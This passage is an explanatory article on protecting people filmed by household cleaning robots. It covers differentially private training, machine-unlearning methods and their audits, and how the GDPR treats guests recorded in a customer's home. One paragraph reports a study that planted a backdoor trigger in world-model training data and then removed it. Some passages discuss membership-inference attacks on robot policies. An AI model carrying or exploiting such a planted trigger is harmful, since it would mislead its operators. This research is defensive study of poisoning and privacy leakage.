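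Luo and colleagues dealt with the same problem in videos that software cuts into short clips. They averaged the gradients of several clips from one video before applying the limit, so the whole video counted as one entry. A robot company could do this for each home, covering every visit. That would protect the household better than counting each visit separately, but it would not fully protect people filmed in more than one home. A nanny filmed in three customers' homes would have a bound of 3ε.

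Private training lowers accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained a network to recognise 101 kinds of activity, and it got 81% right with ε = 5. They started from a model already trained on public video and privately adjusted only about 110,000 of its 36 million weights. Adjusting all the weights privately gave 29%, and starting from scratch gave 5%. On a harder set of 51 activities, the best result at ε = 5 was 57%. They give no non-private score for these video tests, but in a comparable image test accuracy was 90% without private training and 85% with ε = 1.

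For a robot company, this suggests training first on public video or paid volunteers, then making small private adjustments with household footage. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one home, so the number of homes would matter a great deal. With as few cleanings as Tau has done, the noise could easily drown out what the model would learn from the footage. Video world models may be even harder to train this way. When Nasr and colleagues tried differential privacy on their small image generators, training failed even with ε at about 50.

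None of these experiments measured how much differential privacy would worsen a robot's performance at chores. Peng and colleagues tried simpler defences on OpenVLA. Adding noise to the robot's movements reduced the leak but made it much worse at its tasks. Randomly switching off parts of the network worked better, cutting the attack's AUC from about 0.92 to 0.72 while the robot still completed 67% of its tasks, compared with about 70% before. Unlike differential privacy, this method doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

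## Can one home's footage be removed from a trained model?

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help a customer whose footage has already been used to train a model. The only dependable remedy is to train a new model without that footage. Methods that edit the existing weights take less compute and can change how a robot behaves, but researchers keep finding traces of the supposedly forgotten data afterwards.

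Suppose Tau cleans a flat in January, trains a model in February and receives the customer's deletion request in March. Tau can delete the stored files, including the clips it cut for labelling. It can also leave the visit out of the next training run, which mostly means taking it off a list, though the visit still has some influence if that run starts from the February weights. Neither step changes the February model, which may be running on every robot in the fleet. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the visit's effect on those weights.

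### What would count as removal?

Training a model twice on the same footage produces two different sets of weights, because the software starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. So nobody can say exactly which weights the February model would have had without the January visit. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Let *A* be the training method, *D* all the footage, *u* the customer's footage and *U* the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

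$$U(A(D),u)\overset{d}{=}A(D\setminus u)$$

where the symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. In other words, unlearning must produce every possible model exactly as often as retraining without the visit would. The company doesn't have to start again from nothing, as long as its procedure meets this condition.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set *S* of possible models,

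$$P[U(A(D),u)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D\setminus u)\in S]+\delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no result can be more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse.

This is the formula for differential privacy with a different comparison. A company that trained privately with a certain ε already meets the approximate standard at that ε, without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept this as forgetting, because the visit may still have a small influence. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence but also stop the model from learning anything from anyone's data.

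Many methods that researchers call approximate unlearning have no proven ε. Instead, engineers edit the weights and then run tests. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that nearly all methods with proofs are for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and that these methods do not transfer directly to generative AI.

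### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting how much of the training each piece of data can affect.

Suppose a company has footage from 1,000 homes. It divides the homes at random into 20 shards of 50 and trains a separate model on each shard, sharing nothing between the models. To decide on an action, the software runs all 20 models and combines their answers by voting or averaging. If one household asks for deletion, 19 of the models have never used its footage. The company retrains the remaining model on the other 49 homes in its shard, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain everything.

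Slicing reduces the work a little further. Engineers divide each shard into slices, train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before they add each slice. If the departing home is in slice 30, they restart from the copy saved just before that slice. The saving is modest because the later stages use the most data. With *R* slices, the expected cost of one deletion, as a share of retraining the whole shard, is

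$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}$$

so even a huge number of slices leaves two-thirds of the work.

The advantage of sharding shrinks when a company saves up requests and handles them together. If there are *S* shards, a particular shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and escapes all of *K* requests with probability (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

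$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right]$$

| Deletion requests handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding speeds up retraining only while there are fewer than three times as many deletion requests as shards, or 60 requests for 20 shards.

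The table assumes that each request affects one shard. A company that randomly assigned individual visits to shards, instead of whole homes, would lose nearly all the benefit of sharding, because a weekly customer's 50 visits would fall into about 18 of the 20 shards. Keeping each home's footage in a single shard solves this for the customer, but a request from a nanny filmed in three homes could still affect three shards.

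With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster for a model of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for one that reads house numbers. Both lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder task, retraining was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because the model trained on each shard had seen too few examples of each kind of object.

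Robot companies have the same problem, but more severely, because they collect footage from many homes so that one model can learn from all of them. Averaging the models' outputs is also a poor way to combine movements. If ten models steer the hand to the left of a glass and ten steer it to the right, the average steers it into the glass. Voting might avoid that, but the robot would still have to run 20 models several times a second, and OpenVLA alone has 7 billion weights. Bogen and colleagues also point out that engineers cannot convert an existing model to SISA, so a company has to choose it before training.

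These objections are weaker if the company shards only the last stage of training. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used ten shards for a second image collection. The accuracy loss from sharding fell to about four percentage points for the model's single best guess and less than one point for its best five guesses. A robot company could train a base model on public video and footage from paid volunteers, then split only the household footage into shards.

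*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that SISA's guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on the models the company has released. If several customers ask for deletion because a robot seemed to know their hallway, their requests do depend on the model. The paper's proposed remedy includes choosing the shards independently of one another.

A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those customers' footage in a few small shards, so that models trained on the other shards rarely need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this for firms whose users live under different privacy laws. They warn that it could make a model's predictions less fair, for instance if people from a group that the model already treats badly are the most likely to request deletion.

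### Calculating where the weights would have been

An influence-based update estimates where training would have ended without one example, and moves the weights there in a single step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^{*}+H^{-1}\nabla\ell_u(\theta^{*})$$

Here *θ*\* are the trained weights and *ℓ*<sub>u</sub> is the model's error on the unwanted example. *H* describes how sharply the total error on the remaining data curves in each direction.

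Suppose a model has a single weight and is trained with half the squared error on the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10. Its trained weight is their average, 5. The gradient for the 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and *H*, the second derivative of the loss summed over the other four numbers, is 4. To forget the 10, the update adds the gradient divided by *H* to the weight, which gives 5 − 5/4 = 3.75, exactly the average of the other four.

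The answer is exact because the error curve in this example is a parabola. The error of a neural network has a much more complicated shape, and for OpenVLA's 7 billion weights *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries. Engineers have to approximate it, which leaves some of the deleted data's influence in the model. Bourtoule and colleagues describe one version that masks this remaining influence with random noise, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. It works well for simple models such as linear regression, but more complex models need either a base trained on public data or privately trained features.

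Exact arithmetic can, to some extent, remove recordings from world models. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, store running totals for selected layers during training. To forget some recordings, they compute the same totals for those recordings, subtract them from the stored totals and use the result to correct the layers directly, without needing the rest of the training data.

He and Zhang tested data removal on world models of three simulated walking machines. They planted a trigger in the training data that made each model predict movement in the wrong direction. Their method removed the effect completely for two machines. For the third, it cut the rate of reversed predictions from 91% to 8%, about the same as in a model that had never trained on the trigger. Gradient ascent, a common alternative, left the trigger fully working in the models of the first two machines.

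These results are encouraging for world models, but they come from simulated machines, which are very different from household video. A planted fault is also easier to look for than the faint influence of one home's footage. He and Zhang treat everything in a recording after a bad moment as affected too, because their world models carry a memory forward from one moment to the next. By the same reasoning, a company that deleted only the 18 seconds in which a guest was in the kitchen might leave some of the guest's influence in the model.

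### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, changing the weights to raise the model's error on the footage that the company wants it to forget. To protect everything else, engineers usually keep training normally on a retain set, which is data they are allowed to keep:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)-\eta\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

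The number *λ* sets how much the retain set counts.

Engineers can try to remove a home's footage by raising the model's error on it, but knowing when to stop is hard. A model that had never seen a particular kitchen would still wipe the counter fairly well, because it had learned from other counters. If engineers push the error much higher than that model's, the robot becomes worse than one retrained without the footage. An unusual failure in that kitchen could also suggest to an outsider that the company had once trained on it.

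Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, tried this on OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots. Gradient ascent without a retain set removed the unwanted actions most thoroughly but left the model with a task success rate of only 40%. Their own method adds a retain set and edits the layers that matter most to the unwanted behaviour and least to everything else. It removed almost as much and kept success at 78%. Editing only the vision layers worked less well, because the behaviour was spread across the parts of the model that process images, link them to words and choose movements.

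VLA-Forget is designed mainly to remove unwanted behaviours, such as picking up a red cup when told to pick up a blue one. Ranjan and Polyzou say it does not provide certified erasure, and that repeated deletion requests might gradually degrade the robot's performance. Both limits matter to a cleaning company, which would keep receiving requests from different homes for as long as it operated.

Much of the other research on "unlearning" has a different purpose. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the word for correcting a recurring fault in a robot's behaviour. Concept erasure, which *FADE* (2026) applies to video generators, is meant to stop a model from producing a particular subject. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) describes the usual aim for image generators: a prompt for the unwanted concept should produce the picture that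 a harmless substitute would, while other prompts should work as before. This can suit a cartoon character, but a customer's hallway has no name that people would use in a prompt.

### Task vectors and adapters

To make a task vector, engineers train a copy of the model further on the unwanted footage and record how its weights move. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

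$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha(\theta_{\text{copy}}-\theta)$$

where *α* sets the size of the move. The weakness is that footage of one kitchen mostly teaches a robot how to clean kitchens. Subtracting it takes away some of that skill along with whatever was particular to the home.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a frozen model. VLA-Forget makes its edits with adapters, partly so that engineers can undo them if the robot starts to misbehave. This is a problem for deletion because the original weights remain, and anyone who switches the adapter off gets the old model back. Merging the adapter into the weights and destroying the old copies would solve this problem.

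Adapters could work better if a company trained a separate one for each home from the start, using only that home's footage, and deleted it on request. This would be exact unlearning, provided that no other model had learned from the footage. The approach might suit a robot like NEO, which works for one family and could learn where the plates go. But Tau wants footage from each home to improve its work in all the others, and separate adapters would prevent that.

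### When forgotten data come back

If a model has really lost something, training it on unrelated material should not restore it. Researchers have mostly tested this on language models, where they can ask questions and count correct answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models recovering forgotten content after further training on harmless data, which ideally would not happen to a model retrained without that content. *BLUR* (2025) cites an example in which models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after training on general-purpose text. Recovery was stronger when the new text overlapped more with the old.

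*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) measured how quickly further training brings back forgotten knowledge. Most unlearning methods cut accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. One pass of training on similar but different material raised it above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also found that harmless retraining recovered the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models tested.

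A model can also fail to relearn forgotten material because unlearning has ruined the model as a whole. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a modest amount of retraining restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on forgotten material for two unlearning methods. Some other models recovered very little, but their general abilities had already collapsed.

Benchmark scores taken straight after unlearning can therefore look much too good. The TOFU benchmark tests how well language models forget facts about invented authors. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight methods on it, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with keeping other knowledge. When the models had to forget 1% of the authors, the BLADE method scored 0.97, the next best 0.83 and gradient ascent 0.59. One more training pass on the forgotten material damaged the results of both leading methods. This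 test is rather harsh, since any model can relearn material if it is trained on it again. A more informative test would check whether the unlearned model learns the facts faster than a model that was never trained on them.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values so that it runs faster and takes up less memory. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.405, and quantisation then rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the edit disappears. Unlearning methods that make only small changes to the weights, to protect the model's other abilities, are the most vulnerable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models stored at 4 bits per weight tended to recover forgotten knowledge, while those at 8 bits behaved much like the full-precision versions.

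The effect was milder in Ranjan and Polyzou's robot model. At 4 bits, gradient ascent's forgetting score fell from 93 to 80, and VLA-Forget's fell from 93 to 88. But these scores measure how badly the model reproduces the unwanted actions, so they don't show whether someone could detect a particular recording.

Robot companies routinely do both, compressing their models to fit the computer inside a robot and continuing to train them. KTVU reports that Tau describes training as ongoing. If Tau edited a model in March to forget one kitchen, the model would still be trained on similar kitchens in April. Language models recover supposedly forgotten material under similar conditions, though nobody seems to have tested this on household footage.

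Household footage also contains many near-identical clips. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tests unlearning on datasets built to contain similar examples and concludes that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. Deleting one clip of a sink from the training files and editing the model to forget it may achieve little if 200 other clips show the same sink.

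### How would anyone check?

A customer could not tell from watching an edited robot whether it had forgotten the right visit. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li and Zhang, 2026) covers almost exactly the problem a home robot company would face, in which people demonstrate tasks for a robot and some later ask the company to remove their demonstrations.

Li and Zhang check an edited policy in two ways. First, they compare its movements with those of a policy retrained without the removed demonstrations. Retrained policies also differ from one another, so they train several and use the typical difference between them as a floor. An edited policy that reaches the floor is as close to a retrained policy as retrained policies are to each other. Second, they test whether an auditor can still detect that the edited policy was trained on the removed demonstrations.

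The tests covered three kinds of policy on real robots and two sets of simulated tasks. An edit could repair the robot's behaviour without changing the evidence that particular data had been used in training. It could also reduce that evidence while moving the behaviour further from that of a retrained policy. After one edit, a real robot recovered and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, scored by people who did not know which policy they were watching. A company could show customers a result like that without having removed any of the evidence that a membership attack detects.

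This kind of audit depends on retraining, which the edit was meant to avoid. Researchers can use it to find out which methods work, but a company would gain nothing by repeating it for every request. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes instead testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information.

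Examining the weights does not solve the problem either, because one set of weights cannot show which distribution it came from, just as one roll of a die cannot show whether the die is loaded. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced the model. Bourtoule and colleagues also offer the training procedure as the evidence, and assume that the company carries it out honestly.

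A robot company could record which visits it used in each training run, the date of the run and the model the run started from. An auditor could then check whether a deleted visit was used in a later run, or whether a new model was built from old weights. The records need only a code for each visit, so the company could keep them after deleting the video. The auditor would still have to trust the company unless someone outside it held a copy of the records.

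Robots that learn from their owners' corrections during use will need similar records. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) discusses removing one user's corrections from such a robot's policy.

### Filtering what the model produces

A company can leave the model's weights unchanged and block certain outputs. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, since a filtered model may still contain the information.

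For a world model that generates video, a filter could compare each new frame with a stored picture of the customer's home and block any match. The company would then have to keep that picture, or a numerical summary of it, after promising to delete the home's footage. A filter that blurred every generated face would not require a record of whose faces to block, but it would miss some faces, as face detectors do, and would leave a recognisable room visible. Neither filter would protect anyone if the model's weights leaked, because whoever had them could run the model unfiltered.

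Filters are much less useful for a vision-language-action model because it produces no images to block. Membership attacks detect signs of its training data in its movements.

A model may still produce something resembling a person's data even after that data is removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because people had shared photographs that included the character. Similarly, a guest who asked Tau to delete footage of one visit might still appear in footage from another customer's home.

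Someone also has to decide how much footage a deletion request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company should remove only the pictures that show a person alone, or also family photos and pictures with the person in the background. Under the strictest answer, a home robot company might have to delete most of a family's footage at the request of one nanny.

### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest alternative to editing a model is to replace it regularly. The company collects deletion requests for, say, three months, then trains the next model without the affected footage. If training starts from weights that were never trained on household footage, one run fulfils every request exactly, including those from weekly customers with hundreds of hours of video.

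Training OpenVLA, for example, took 64 graphics processors about two weeks, or roughly 21,500 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, repeating the run would cost about $43,000. If 50 people asked for deletion in a quarter, retraining separately for each would cost over $2 million, while retraining once for all of them would cost about $860 per request. Using SISA with 20 shards, handling the 50 requests one by one would cost about $107,500. Handling them together would cost almost as much as one full retraining, because the requests would touch nearly every shard. SISA is therefore useful mainly for answering a request quickly.

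Companies improve their robots partly by training new models, so some of the retraining needed to remove a home's footage will happen anyway. A company that had already planned to train a new model that quarter would pay almost nothing extra. The main expense is starting from clean weights each time instead of continuing from the last model. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company that retrains from scratch loses the benefit of all its earlier training and might have to retrain many times.

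A customer who asks for deletion the day after a training run would wait three months for a model trained without their footage, while the old one stayed in use in other people's homes. The company also has to withdraw the old model when the new one is ready, including the copies on robots that customers own and any saved versions that engineers might build on later.

### Is Tau right?

Tau is right that it cannot un-train the models it already has. No known method can remove the footage of one cleaning visit from a large neural network and guarantee that nothing remains. Approximate methods might make a model behave as though it had never been trained on footage of the kitchen, but Tau could not honestly tell the customer that the footage had been deleted.

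The statement would mislead customers who took it to mean that their footage must influence Tau's robots for ever, because Tau could train another model without it. Tau's household collection is still small, so retraining on it might well cost less than OpenVLA's original training run. The cost will grow as Tau collects more footage and trains larger models, so there is good reason to set up a schedule now.

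Tau's other limit, that it cannot remove individual visits once footage has entered the training pipeline, is harder to justify. Until training begins, the footage is still a set of files, and Tau can delete a visit's clips if it knows which ones they are. Identifying them can be difficult because developers often do not organise training data by the person it came from, as Bogen and colleagues note. But Tau books visits by address and lets customers ask for their video to be deleted, so it could label every clip with its visit with very little effort.

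Tau could also promise a date by which it will retire every model trained on a deleted visit, and promise not to build later models from those weights. Both promises would be exact, and an auditor could check them against training records. They would not cover copies of the old weights that Tau had already given to others.

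## How does the GDPR treat people recorded by someone else's robot?

A company's offer to delete footage mostly helps the customer, who has an account and knows about the recording. The GDPR also protects anyone else who is identifiable from the footage. Under the present rules, a robot company would struggle to justify training a model on a guest's recognisable face unless the guest had agreed. It would also have to tell the guest about the recording straight away, which makers of home cameras usually leave to their customers.

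In an invented example, Lotte rents a robot for her flat in Antwerp from a company with an office in the EU. Her friend Wim comes to dinner with his six-year-old daughter, Noor. The robot carries plates to the kitchen while they eat, filming with its microphones off, and a remote operator takes over when it gets stuck. The company stores the video with the faces unblurred and trains its next model on it, much as Tau does. Lotte accepted the terms, but Wim has never heard of the company.

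### Is Wim's picture personal data?

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), a case about a home security camera, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a recorded image of a person is personal data if it makes it possible to identify that person. The GDPR's preamble adds that the test covers any means of identification that the company or somebody else is reasonably likely to use. Unblurred footage of Wim is plainly personal data even though the company doesn't know his name, because a labelling worker might know him, a face search engine might find him, and the company could ask Lotte who came to dinner.

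Blurred footage is harder to classify. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that pseudonymised data, which a holder can link to a person only with additional information kept separately, are not necessarily personal for everyone who has them. Someone who bought blurred clips without Lotte's address might therefore hold no personal data about Wim. The GDPR still applies to the robot company, because its robot had to capture Wim's face before any software could blur it, and capturing it already counts as processing.

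### Why the household exemption doesn't cover the company

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. Without this household exemption, people would need a legal basis to film their own birthday parties.

*Ryneš* is the leading case on how far the exemption goes. After unknown people repeatedly attacked his family and broke their windows, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and only he had access to the recordings. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, the video made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people without their consent, not informing them and not reporting the system.

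The Court read the exemption narrowly, because it takes away protection for a fundamental right and because the activity has to be "purely" personal. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from its owner's private setting, so Ryneš could not use the exemption. His camera could still be lawful, and the Court said national courts could take account of his interest in protecting his family and property.

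Lotte's robot films inside her own flat, which puts her in a much better position than Ryneš. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, thought the ruling could apply beyond fixed cameras, and a robot that takes the rubbish to a shared hallway would test that. But location is a rather poor guide here, because the video of Lotte's dinner leaves her flat even though the robot doesn't. A 2016 case note, *The Expanding Scope of the Data Protection Directive*, criticises the "spatial logic" of *Ryneš* as both too broad and too narrow.

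Recital 18, part of the GDPR's preamble, limits the household exemption to activities with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity", and states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household data processing. So if Lotte looks at a clip to find out who broke a glass, she is exempt, but the company that stores the clip is not.

Lotte's own exemption is less secure if she pays a lower rent in return for footage of her guests, since that looks a little like a commercial deal. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused the exemption to Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about people they visited from door to door, because their preaching reached beyond their private lives and some of the information went to their congregations. A court could reason similarly about a resident who knowingly lets a robot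 send pictures of visitors to a company. That would be harsh on an ordinary customer, and a regulator with limited staff would very probably pursue the company instead.

Residents do sometimes lose these cases. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes *Fairhurst v Woodard*, a 2021 case in which an English county court applied Britain's version of the GDPR. The judge sided with a woman whose neighbour's Ring cameras filmed her property, and especially criticised microphones that could pick up speech 20 metres away.

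The company cannot use the household exemption, even when its robot works in a private kitchen, because the exemption covers only natural persons, meaning human beings.

### Who is the controller?

The controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, carries most of the duties under the GDPR. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Some camera makers tell customers that the customer is the controller. Liu and colleagues quote Google Nest's policy: "You are the controller of these data and Nest is a processor". Ring takes the same approach in its European terms.

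That can be right for a doorbell clip that the maker stores and only the owner uses, but not for training. Lotte wanted a clean table and did not decide to have the footage used to improve the robot. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, regardless of its contract. The company is therefore the controller when it trains on the footage from Lotte's dinner.

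If Lotte lost the household exemption, she could be jointly responsible for the filming but not for the training, by analogy with *Fashion ID* (2019). In that case, the Court held that a shop which put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, because the shop had made the collection possible and benefited from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

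| What happens to the footage | The company's role | Lotte's role |
|---|---|---|
| The operator uses live video to clear the table | Controller, or arguably Lotte's processor | Exempt |
| The robot sends the video to the company's storage for training | Controller | Exempt, or at worst a joint controller |
| Engineers train a model on it | Controller | None |
| Lotte saves a clip and shows it to her sister | Processor, if it only stores the clip | Exempt |
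| Lotte posts the clip publicly | Depends on whose site she uses | Controller |

If Lotte and the company were joint controllers, Article 26 would let Wim exercise his rights against either of them. The company could not send him back to Lotte by citing a clause that made her responsible for her guests. A service like Tau's would have even less basis for holding the customer responsible, because Tau brings and steers the robot, and the customer controls neither the cameras nor the storage.

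### What would allow training on a guest's face?

Under Article 6, a controller needs at least one of six legal bases for each purpose. For training, a robot company's realistic options are contract, consent and legitimate interests.

**Contract.** This basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data it is. Wim has no contract, so this basis cannot cover him. It probably doesn't cover training on Lotte's data either. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract, and a robot can clear a table without the company using the video to train later models.

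**Consent.** Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to be able to prove it. Wim has said nothing, and staying in the room is not enough. Under the 2020 guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, walking into an area marked as monitored is not by itself the clear affirmative action that consent requires. A sign on Lotte's door would inform Wim, but he would not consent by ringing the bell.

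The company could ask Wim for consent, perhaps on a screen or through the operator. But he would have to be able to refuse without any real disadvantage, and people find it awkward to refuse at a friend's table, especially if the robot then stops working. If he refused, it would be better for the robot to keep working and the company to discard the video. If he agreed, he could change his mind at any time, and withdrawing would have to be as easy as agreeing. Training already done would remain lawful, but the company could not rely on his consent for any further training.

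Lotte's consent may not count as freely given. Under Article 7(4), assessing whether consent is free requires taking "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on agreeing to data processing that the service doesn't need. The GDPR's preamble presumes that such consent is not free. Tau's customers cannot get a clean without agreeing to training, so Tau would have difficulty relying on consent if it made the same offer in Europe.

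A company could fix this by offering a real alternative. In the Meta case, the Court accepted that people who refuse may have to pay an "appropriate fee" for an equivalent service. If Lotte could rent the robot for €500 a month by agreeing to training or €550 by refusing, she would seem to have a choice. If the second price were €2,500, hardly anyone would call her consent free, although the company might reply that this was the robot's real cost. Tau's opening price was a fifth of a competitor's, so this could become a serious dispute, and regulators would have to look at the company's costs to settle it.

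Noor is six, too young to consent for herself. The GDPR's age limit for consent, which each country sets between 13 and 16, applies only when a company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child. Nobody is offering Noor such a service, so national rules on parental authority apply, and a parent would have to decide for her. Lotte can't consent on Noor's behalf, even in her own home.

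AI companies most often use **legitimate interests** as their legal basis for training. The company must have a real and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned.

A company can easily establish a legitimate interest in developing a robot that can clear a table. In 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court held that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is lawful.

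The company will have more trouble showing that it needs the faces. The processing is not necessary if the company could achieve the same thing about as well by less intrusive means. Blurring faces barely affected object recognition in the ImageNet experiments, and Hub Labs built a large training collection by cutting out other people's faces. The company's best reply is that cutting would ruin this footage, because Wim and Noor are at the table the whole time and a robot that clears plates around people has to learn how arms and glasses move. But software can hide a face and leave the arms visible. If the model also has to learn where people are looking, the company can film paid adults. Unless it could show that blurred footage made its robot clearly worse at the job, its case for keeping Wim's face would probably fail on necessity.

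Weighing the interests further weakens the company's case. The GDPR's preamble gives particular weight to what people can reasonably expect, and few dinner guests expect footage of them to train a robot. Under the EDPB's video guidelines, a sign does not change what someone can objectively expect, so a notice on the door would not solve this. Noor's presence counts heavily against the company because Article 6 singles out children. The company could argue that it never tries to identify its customers' guests, and that a model which outputs only movements is unlikely to reveal them.

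In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more generous to an AI developer. It refused to stop Meta from training on its adult users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. Some of those posts contained other people's data, just as Lotte's footage shows Wim. But the situation was very different from recording video inside a private flat, because the users had made their posts public, Meta had announced its plans, and users could object beforehand.

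A company that blurred the guests before training, told them about the recording and let them object would have a reasonable case. Guests who object or ask for deletion later may have other remedies, including against the model, and these depend partly on the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models.

### When does a face become biometric data?

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify somebody uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. According to the preamble, photographs do not automatically qualify as biometric data, so Wim's face in an ordinary video file is personal data but not biometric data.

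The video would become biometric data if the company computed a face template from it to recognise him again. If Tau keeps its promise not to build templates or match faces across visits, the video would therefore stay outside this part of Article 9. This part also does not cover software that only locates a face to blur it, or software that labels somebody "adult" or "child" without trying to single them out. The EDPB's guidelines give the example of a shop that estimates customers' age and sex for its advertising without creating templates.

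The position could easily change if the robot learns to recognise Lotte so that it takes instructions only from her. To tell Wim apart from Lotte, it has to compute a template of his face as well. The EDPB describes the same problem in a hotel that uses facial recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system also scans every other guest, which is unlawful unless those guests have agreed too. Leaving Wim unnamed doesn't help if the robot recognises him as the visitor from last Thursday, because it has still singled him out.

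Article 9 also protects information about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other matters. A video of the dinner might show Wim praying before he eats, or taking an insulin injection. The EDPB is fairly relaxed about incidental details. In its view, video of a person in a wheelchair is not health data unless the controller uses it to deduce something sensitive. The Court's Meta judgment is stricter. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition applies as soon as the set contains one sensitive item. A company that films whole evenings in people's homes will collect some sensitive data, and it's hard to see which exception would cover a guest who hasn't agreed.

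### Telling guests that they are on camera

The GDPR's rules on informing people depend on whether a company collects their personal data directly or gets them from another source. Article 13 covers direct collection and requires the company to inform the person at the time, unless the person already has the information. When the data come from another source, the company usually has up to a month under Article 14, and it doesn't have to inform people at all if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A robot company would prefer Article 14 to apply, since finding someone who visited a customer's home once takes a lot of work.

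The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out most of that argument in December 2025, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025). The case concerned a Stockholm public transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras. The cameras recorded images and sound throughout each shift, according to Pingen's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (2026). A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) adds that the system normally overwrote the footage after a minute. The Swedish privacy authority fined the company, partly for telling passengers too little. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly.

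The judges disagreed, holding that collection can be direct even if the person does nothing and doesn't know about it, so observing somebody through a camera is enough. Article 14 applies when the controller has no direct contact with the person and obtains the data from another source. In *Ryneš*, eleven years earlier, the Court had mentioned the old directive's exception for disproportionate effort as one way to accommodate a home camera. That exception now seems of little use to anyone who does the filming.

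A camera that moves around among people who never asked for it closely resembles a home robot. A company might still argue that it gets Wim's data from another source, because the video comes from Lotte, who rents the machine. That argument is weak when the company designed the robot to send it the video and its own operator was watching, though it would be reasonable if Lotte had filmed the dinner for herself and later sold the clip. Article 14 more plausibly applies to a lab that buys household video from a collector like MicroAGI.

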